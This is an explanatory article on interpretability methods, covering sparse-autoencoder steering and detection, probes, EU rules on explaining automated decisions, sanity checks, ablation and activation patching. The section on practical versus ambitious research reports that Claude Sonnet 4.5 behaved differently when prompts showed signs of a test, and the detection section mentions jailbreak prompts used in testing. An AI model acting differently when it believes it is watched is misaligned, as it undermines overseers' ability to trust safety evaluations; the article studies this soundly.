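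They multiply each feature's direction by its weight in a topic, add up the results and scale the sum to length 1. While Gemma writes, they replace the hidden state's component along this vector with a fixed amount, the strength. For instance, if the vector were (1, 0) and the state (3, 2), a strength of 10 would change the state to (10, 2). Given a sports topic and the opening "A text about", the model wrote about unrelated subjects at strengths of 10 and 20, but about basketball from 30 upwards.

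For each topic, a language model then chose the most relevant text from a set, half of which had been steered at various strengths. With the topics from mechanistic LDA, it chose a steered text between 84 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But 80 per cent of these successes came from strengths of 30 or more, where the text also became less natural. Its perplexity under the original model rose from 6.2 without steering to between 7.5 and 8.9 at a strength of 30, and to between 11 and 20 at 50. Zheng and colleagues describe these values as close to normal, which is fair only for the lower strengths.

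The two results are compatible because Girrbach and Akata doubt that single features are good controls, while Zheng and colleagues steer with weighted sums of many. Vectors built from all of a topic's features raised the probability of documents on that topic more than vectors built from one, five or ten features, which is roughly what Girrbach and Akata would expect. The SAEs also differ. Girrbach and Akata's SAE takes finished document embeddings from a model that writes no text, so there is no text generation to steer, whereas Zheng and colleagues change hidden states that later layers of Gemma use.

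Drawing conclusions about steering from the derivation is also weak in itself. Each theme in the continuous topic model is a direction, so a feature can be both a theme and a direction. Whether adding that direction changes what a model writes depends on the later layers, which the derivation does not cover.

The steering results also do not settle whether single features are poor controls. Steering with a feature for basketball scores may make a model write about basketball scores without making sports articles in general much more likely. To test this, researchers would have to steer with one feature at a time and judge the text against that feature's description.

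## What does each field want an explanation for?

Explainable AI, topic modelling and interpretability research share much of their mathematics, but researchers use them to describe different things to different people, so a success in one field can be a failure in another. For example, a historian who uses a feature to sort a thousand speeches only needs its theme to fit the speeches, while someone who wants to change what a model writes needs to know whether adjusting that feature changes the text as intended.

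| | Explainable AI | Topic modelling | Interpretability research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it describes | A decision | A collection of documents | A model |
| Who needs it | The person affected, a user or an operator | Someone studying the collection | People who build or audit the model |
| Typical question | Why did the bank refuse this loan? | What are these speeches about? | How does the model arrive at its answer? |
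| When it succeeds | The reader can understand, predict or contest the decision | The topics are coherent, distinct and fit the documents | The description predicts what happens when someone changes the hidden states |

People within one field can want different explanations. A person whose loan application failed wants to know about that one decision, while the bank's staff want to know when the system tends to go wrong. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call explanations of a single prediction local and explanations of a model's overall behaviour global. They also distinguish models that are transparent by design, such as decision trees. A bank that used a small decision tree could read the reasons for a refusal from the tree's branches and would need none of the methods in the earlier sections.

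### What does the law require?

In the European Union, the law requires explanations of some decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused a customer a mobile contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more.

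The court held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. It could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, if the pass mark were 50 and she had scored 46, the agency might explain that two more years at the same address would have added five points. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not satisfy this duty. An agency that claims trade secrecy has to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

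A plot of hidden states would not meet this duty by itself. Suppose the agency used a neural network and sent the customer a UMAP plot on which her point lay among those of people it had rated poorly. Even if the plot were accurate, she would learn only that the network represented her much as it represented them. She could not tell which of her data had put her there or what would have changed the result. One of the GDPR's recitals encourages visualisation where appropriate, and a bar chart of how much each item of data raised or lowered her score would come much closer to what the court described. The agency could also find out what would have changed the result by rerunning the model with altered data, without examining any hidden states.

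Article 86 of the EU AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

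Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could also cover a bank employee's decision to refuse a loan after looking at a score. Then even a perfect analysis of the model wouldn't fully explain the system's role, which also depends on how the employee used the score.

It is less clear when people can start to use this right. The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* that amendments adopted that summer left this date unchanged. But Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendments postponed Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a plain reading it already applies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk,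 and an organisation could argue that Article 86 has no practical effect until those rules apply.

### Can a sparse autoencoder detect a known concept?

An SAE can serve as a topic model, a detector or a set of controls, and its results differ greatly between these uses. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs as detectors of prompts in which a user wants to do harm. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts because, if the features match the concepts that a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

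The researchers trained classifiers on hidden states from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as those that quoted a harmful request but asked only for its word count. The test prompts used jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training.

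An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features did very well on familiar kinds of prompt but noticeably worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original hidden state, its AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts, which would be a problem for a single feature, as the toy matrix shows. The money feature is 1 for both "debt" and "bank", so it can't pick out words that are purely financial. A probe that subtracts the water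 weight from the money weight gives 2 for "loan", 1 for "debt" and zero or less for the other three words.

The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because the SAE had helped the researchers clean the probe's training data. One of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers then noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe trained on the original data might also have learned to detect questions.

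*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion on a much broader set of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers built on SAE features did no better overall than those built on the original hidden states, even with little data or unreliable labels. Simple methods were also about as good as SAEs at finding flaws in datasets.

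### Can it control what a model writes?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on the same 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, some of which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the final score zero.

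| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The "difference between averages" is the average hidden state for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. It was the best detector, but it steered far less well than a simple prompt. The linear probe was nearly as good at detection and even worse at steering. A direction that detects a concept very well can therefore be almost useless for making a model produce it.

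Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has two units. Unit 1 contains the concept plus some noise, and unit 2 contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1, which cancels the noise and leaves the concept, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only unit 1, so its direction is (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction to the hidden state would also lower unit 2, which has nothing to do with the concept.

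The SAE's poor detection score came mostly from its labels. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine-tenths of the gap to the linear probe, but steering did not improve.

More recent work suggests that better labels can also help with steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) steered with one feature at a time and judged the resulting text against that feature's label, the kind of test needed in the dispute over themes and controls. They took their labels from tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. A feature got a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They kept only the 50 best matches and chose a separate steering strength for each.

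On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small number of additional weights. Prompting was better overall, but the features came close to it at getting the concept into the text. Jørgensen and Hansen also used a filter that favoured features with a strong effect on the output. Removing it made only a modest difference, so features they chose just for matching the text usually also influenced what the model wrote.

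This is good evidence that some single features can steer a model, contrary to the general view of Girrbach and Akata. But the comparison with LoRA favours the features, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts and the Stack Exchange tags seem to be easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. More importantly, Jørgensen and Hansen started with features and kept those that had a good label. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may find no suitable feature in the SAE.

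### Finding themes that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the negative results come from tasks that suit SAEs poorly. In both detection and steering, the researcher names the concept in advance, and many good methods already exist for working with known concepts. SAEs should be more useful for finding concepts the researcher doesn't yet know, such as the themes that make readers click on a newspaper headline.

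A linear probe trained to predict clicks would combine all the reasons for clicking into one direction, whereas an SAE lists candidate reasons separately. The newspaper can then read the labels of those that best predict clicks. Features learned from headlines include protest and economic inequality, and one learned from speeches in the US Congress responds to complaints that Congress is doing nothing. These concepts are familiar, but a researcher may not have thought to test them.

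The distinction fits the evidence fairly well. SAEs did well as topic models, where nobody names the themes beforehand. But other topic models can also find unnamed themes, so this success doesn't by itself show that an SAE is the best tool. Another reason for caution is that Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods worked about as well for finding an unexpected flaw in a dataset, which is a kind of discovery.

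An SAE may also miss most of the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Results like this depend on how researchers construct the data. On the artificial dataset of Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs recovered 80 of 100 features almost perfectly.

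An incomplete list of features matters more to some users than to others. A newspaper can test a theme on new headlines, and a theme that passes is useful even if the SAE has missed many others. But if an auditor wants to know whether a model has a dangerous tendency, the missing features could be the important ones.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. The Austrian credit case shows how the two can differ. Equal weighting is easy to understand and sounds reasonable. But according to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the agency gave the customer suggested she was creditworthy, while the actual assessment had found the opposite. The Court of Justice of the EU held that the agency would have to explain any such difference, but did not settle the facts.

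The judgment therefore requires an explanation to describe the principles that the agency actually applied, and to do so concisely and intelligibly. This rules out both a plausible story that misstates those principles and a complete list of calculations, even if the list is faithful.

Topic modelling has a different standard. Suppose a topic model finds a clear theme of self-employment in the applications that a bank's network refused. The theme may be coherent and describe the applications correctly, even if the network based its decisions on postcodes. It would then still be useful in a study of who gets refused, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the refusals, and applicants who acted on it might change jobs for nothing. To check whether employment affects the network's decisions, the bank could change the employment details in some applications, leave everything else the same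 and see whether the decisions change.

In AxBench, a classifier that only counted words detected concepts in text with an AUC of 0.914, almost as high as the 0.940 of a linear probe on the model's hidden states. If word counts are enough to find a concept, finding it in the hidden states as well is weak evidence that the model uses it.

Features that matter in a model can also make poor topics. Before building topics, Zheng and colleagues discarded nearly half of an SAE's features, mainly those for things like grammar and formatting. That makes sense for finding out what a collection of poems is about, but a description of how the model writes would be badly incomplete without grammar.

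### Practical tasks or complete understanding?

Interpretability researchers disagree about what counts as success. Barez and colleagues call the two main positions pragmatic and ambitious. Pragmatic researchers choose tasks that they can measure on today's models and that resemble problems they expect with more powerful ones. They will use any method that works, even one that ignores hidden states. In one such study, researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when a prompt contained signs of a test. They used a steering vector to suppress its awareness of being tested and examined how it then behaved. This made the safety tests more informative but didn't explain how the model recognises a test.

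Ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole computation. They argue that partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure or a deceptive process in the part nobody understands. They also want to measure progress with tests that start lenient and become stricter. For example, a good description of a feature should let someone predict when the feature will be active, and a circuit should be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. Barez and colleagues note that this work takes a lot of resources for large models and that current tools fall far short of the goal.

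Smith and colleagues argue on practical grounds against waiting for complete understanding. They reason that if sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are eventually going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something possible that simpler methods do not. They also doubt that a model has one true set of concepts for an SAE to find. After seeing their own results and those of other groups, they made improving SAEs a lower research priority, but kept them as a tool for investigating unexplained behaviour.

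An ambitious researcher could reply that the probe succeeded because the team had thousands of labelled examples of harmful intent. No such examples exist for a failure nobody has imagined, so an almost perfect probe for a known danger is little help in finding an unknown one. Smith and colleagues partly accept this, since they regard the discovery of unexpected features as a reason to use unsupervised methods.

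A poor result on a practical task can also be hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. In the steering tests, the same family of SAEs went from far below LoRA to roughly the same level after Jørgensen and Hansen changed how they chose and labelled the features, so the earlier score had measured the labels as well as the SAE.

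Still, practical probing tests revealed a weakness that the usual measures had not. Years of work on reconstructing hidden states accurately with few active features had not made SAEs good detectors of harmful intent. Comparing a method with a simple alternative is better evidence of its usefulness than those measures are. But no set of successful tasks is enough to show that a model has no hidden dangerous tendency. The ambitious researchers are right about that, even if their own methods cannot yet show it either.

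Some researchers change the model instead of the method. They train networks with few connections or few active units, so the computation is easier to follow from the start. This is a practical engineering step towards the ambitious goal, but Barez and colleagues are unsure whether it can lead to complete understanding.

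## How can you tell whether a picture shows the model or an artefact?

Both practical and ambitious researchers need pictures that depend on the model, not just on the method or the data. t-SNE maps, for example, have shown clear clusters in data that had almost none. Four general tests can catch such artefacts: repeating the method on a network with random weights, repeating it with random labels, intervening on the hidden states, and checking whether the picture helps predict what happens on new inputs. Each test is stricter than the one before, so a picture that passes one can still fail the next.

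### Random weights

We can test a picture by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, keeping the architecture and inputs the same, and applying the method again. The randomised network has learned nothing, so if the two pictures are much the same, the original does not show what training added.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether saliency maps, heat maps that score each pixel's influence on an image classifier, depend on the network's weights. The researchers randomised the weights one block of layers at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. The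 guided backpropagation maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the answer depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers, but the rank correlation between the signed scores and those in the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's shape shows through whatever the weights are, and a viewer could easily have missed that the scores had changed completely.

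Researchers soon began designing methods to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input to make its maps much more sensitive to the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome can depend on how researchers draw the random weights. Others have applied the test to more kinds of model, including object detectors in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) and a new type of image classifier in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). The test is easy to pass, though. Even a method that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern of dots would pass, because new weights would give new dots.

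Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have done worse than many people expected in comparisons between trained and random models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each of 100 features from each SAE, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. The scores for these judgements were similar for random and trained models in many settings, especially for the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control where every token received a new random embedding each time it appeared.

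*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomised the SAE instead of the model. Its baselines kept either the encoder or the decoder's directions at or near their random starting values and trained the rest:

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated score for descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
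| Making targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of these baselines is not fully random. Training could move its directions as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, so up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length could come from training. Even so, the gaps are small enough that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

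Training does affect the features that SAEs find, but the usual scores for descriptions do not measure the difference well. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models each tended to respond to one particular token. One responded to "trainers", for example, whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Earlier studies had also found clear differences between trained and random models, in one-layer transformers and chess models. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, most of the features that normally reappear with every seed disappeared.

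Random networks can produce readable features because they preserve structure already in the text. If a token's embedding is a sum of three directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives a sum of three new directions, and an SAE may be able to find those too.

### Random labels

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the structure of the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. For a probe that predicts one of 45 parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from 1 to 45. "Loan" might get 17 and "river" 3, and each word kept its label wherever it occurred. No rule of grammar connects the labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is

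accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels.

On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe and a small neural network were almost equally accurate:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The second probe gained 0.1 points on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6 per cent, but more selective, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read from it.

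Low selectivity is harder to interpret than high selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on parts of speech, although other experiments suggested that the method learned little by itself. Hidden states usually contain the identity of the word, so a probe can get random labels right by using information that is in the hidden states.

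Random labels also need to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore created control labels by shuffling the real ones among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had learned more than position.

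Random labels can test saliency maps too. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape could not have helped the network predict labels for new images.

### Ablation, patching and steering

To show that a network uses what a picture displays, researchers have to change the hidden state and observe the output, because neither kind of control can show this.

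Ablation removes something from a model, such as a unit, a direction or a group of components. The researcher runs the model normally, runs it again with the chosen values replaced, and measures how much performance falls. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages, random values and values from another input as the usual replacements. The choice of replacement can change the result. Setting the very large activations in Llama 2 7B to zero nearly halved accuracy, while setting them to their averages had no effect.

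Barez and colleagues define two scores for such tests. Necessity is the share of performance lost when we ablate a component, and sufficiency is the share that remains when we ablate everything else. If a model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, 20 per cent without the component and 48 per cent with only that component intact, the component's necessity is 1 − 20/80 = 0.75 and its sufficiency is 48/80 = 0.6. These scores need a reference point because guessing still gets about 50 per cent of yes-or-no questions right, so for a model that normally scores 80 per cent on them, necessity could hardly exceed 1 − 50/80 = 0.375. Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random sets of components of the same size for comparison.

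Ablation can miss a component that has a backup. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, removing one changes nothing, and both appear unnecessary. Copying a state in can reveal them. This is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note is also known as causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs:

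1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model continues with "Paris", and save its hidden states.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the state at one layer and position with the saved state from the first run.

Suppose we score each run by how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome". If the scores for the three runs are 4, −4 and 2, the patch recovers

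(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75

of the difference. The copied state is then enough to move the answer most of the way to "Paris" in this context. Where the patch works also matters. Copying the entire residual stream at the last layer and last position always produces "Paris", because the model computes its next word from that vector alone. Researchers therefore repeat the test over many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

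Steering, which adds a direction to the hidden state, can show that the direction produces a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it that way. Steering is also informative when it fails. OmniLens displayed many toxic words at one location, but subtracting the toxicity direction there made the output more toxic. Swapping "spider" for "ant" with the Jacobian lens was a stricter test, because the swap did not include the new answer.

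A strong intervention may also affect everything else the model does. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If steering changes the target by 60 points and two controls by 20 each, specificity is 60/100 = 0.6.

### When an intervention misleads

An intervention can give the expected output by a route that the network never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three units. In a version with simple numbers, the units have the values (x, 0, x) for an input x, and the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3. Unit 1 follows the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends only on unit 3.

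Now suppose we patch from x = 3 into x = 1, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the two idle units. The states are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1). The patch changes the second to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if we had patched unit 3. No real input gives unit 2 a value of 1, so the patch has created a new route to the right answer. A researcher might wrongly conclude from this result that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0).

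One check is to remove the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and patch again. Removing unit 1 leaves only unit 2, which is 0 in both runs, so the patch now does nothing. This shows that the earlier effect was an illusion.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) showed that common interventions often move hidden states outside their natural range. The paper calls this shift harmless if it has no effect on later layers and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. Its remedy is to train interventions to stay closer to natural states, which makes pernicious shifts less likely but does not rule them out. Researchers have argued about how often pernicious shifts arise in practice. This is hard to settle because, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains, nobody knows which interventions in a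 real network succeeded for the right reason. Measuring the distance from natural states doesn't settle it either, because both kinds of shift increase that distance.

The choice of prompts also matters. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different versions of patching can lead to different conclusions, and recommends corrupting the prompt by swapping tokens for similar ones. Some other methods of corruption seemed to cause unusual behaviour, though the evidence was tentative.

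### Predicting new inputs

An explanation can fit the inputs it was based on but fail on others, as the label for BERT's unit 221 did when the dataset changed. Researchers therefore set some inputs aside when forming an explanation, then check whether it predicts the activations on those inputs.

Language models now do most of this scoring. In simulation, a model reads a description of a feature and predicts the feature's value at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In detection, the model uses the description to pick out the passages where the feature is active. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens highlighted and judges whether the feature is active on those tokens. For a feature described as "words for borrowed money", it should accept a sentence with "loan" highlighted and reject the same sentence with "late" highlighted.

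Heap and colleagues used fuzzing for their main results, so a high score shows only that the description fits the feature, not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. These tests also don't measure effects on the output. A stricter test would use the explanation to predict what an intervention will do. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing a method's importance scores with the measured effects of ablating or patching the same components.

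For tests with people, they propose a simple measure:

accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

For the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, the gain after the last round was 32.6 points with CRAFT and 21.2 points with Grad-CAM. CRAFT's gain was negative on the task with two kinds of fox, so a large gain on one task may not carry over to another.

A person can also predict a model's output correctly for the wrong reason. If every wolf is pictured in snow, someone who thinks the model looks for snow will make the same predictions as someone who thinks it looks for white. Only an image such as a wolf on white sand can distinguish the two explanations.

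### The dead salmon and the case for statistics

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested a huge number of places without correcting for it and some passed by chance. Searching a network for units that respond to a label carries the same risk. If we test 4,096 units that are unrelated to the label and accept any match that chance would produce at most 5 per cent of the time, we can expect about 205 false discoveries. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests.

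*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with an untrained BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in the network's hidden states correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than guessing. A correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations. Results that clearly beat guessing but are no better than those from a random network are harder to deal with.

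For those cases, the paper proposes a formal test. We apply the method to the trained network and to B random ones, and count how many random networks score at least as high. The p-value is

(1 + that number) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 random networks are enough to reach 1/21, just under 0.05. When the researchers ran the test with 100 random networks, familiar results became weaker:

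- Probes for positive and negative reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks.
- Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers.
- Probes for the coordinates of places had an R² of about 0.45 on Pythia 160M's word embeddings alone. Passing these through random layers reduced it to about 0.38, and the trained model's final layers did significantly better than that.

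BERT may still contain information about sentiment. Even a random network gives "awful" and "superb" different vectors, and a probe can learn which is which. The test measures what training added, which matters if someone claims that the model computes sentiment, but not if they only want a detector that works.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that better controls are not enough, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well. It recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, with their uncertainty. Even if each network has one true algorithm, the paper argues, better methods could identify it only if the evidence ruled out the alternatives. The paper exempts exploratory work, which seems sensible, since a picture used only to suggest a hypothesis does not need a significance test.

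Studies of circuits support the concern about competing explanations. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that a connection's measured effect varies greatly from input to input, and that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. They recommend resampling the data many times and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap.

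In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried 15,840 combinations of settings from published work on one task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement about how the model works. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. About 48 per cent of the statements located the behaviour mainly in early layers and about 44 per cent in late ones. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1 per cent, compared with 38.2 per cent for random circuits. The circuits therefore do contain information, but two auditors could still reach contradictory conclusions about the same model.

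*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls for statistical corrections when researchers screen thousands of neurons, and for a measure, similar to R² in regression, of how much of a behaviour a circuit explains.

### A common framework

Barez and colleagues propose that researchers evaluate every method in five ways:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match real effects? | Correlation with the effects of ablation |
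| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Performance recovered with reconstructed states |
| Stability | Does the result survive irrelevant changes? | Agreement across seeds and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components responsible? | Necessity, sufficiency and specificity |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Gain in people's predictions |

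We can measure an SAE's completeness, for example, by replacing the hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions. If the model's prediction error is 3 normally, 9 with the states set to zero and 3.6 with the reconstructions, the SAE recovers (9 − 3.6)/(9 − 3) = 0.9 of the performance lost by zeroing the states. Stability matters for interventions as well as for labels. Squires and Ravikumar point out that if two seeds give different dictionaries, changing "the same" concept will change the hidden state in different ways.

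Under the proposed protocol, researchers specify the model, layers and behaviour, and choose baselines. They then apply the method with different seeds and settings, and report all five dimensions, including failures. Reporting all five would make it harder to publish only the most flattering measure. But full evaluation is expensive, especially when it involves people, and Barez and colleagues admit that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. Their suggested baselines include random directions but not random networks, so the salmon test would be a useful addition.

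### A checklist for a published picture

- Find out who chose the examples. A few striking units or sentences may not be typical of the rest.
- Look for the same picture from a network with random weights. If there isn't one, the pattern may come from the text or the architecture.
- If the evidence is a probe, compare its accuracy with random labels and with a simple method that only counts words.
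- Ask how many units, features and layers the researchers searched, and whether they corrected for the search.
- Check whether the result survives another seed, another dataset and other reasonable settings.
- If the picture is a flat map, look for distances measured in the full space.
- If the researchers intervened, check that the new values were ones the network could normally produce, and that random changes of the same size had less effect.
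- See whether other behaviours changed too.
- Look for predictions about new inputs, especially ones on which a simpler explanation would predict something else.
- Match the wording to the evidence. "The state contains X" needs a probe with good controls, "X can change the output" needs an intervention, and "the model uses X" needs an intervention that keeps to states the model reaches on its own.
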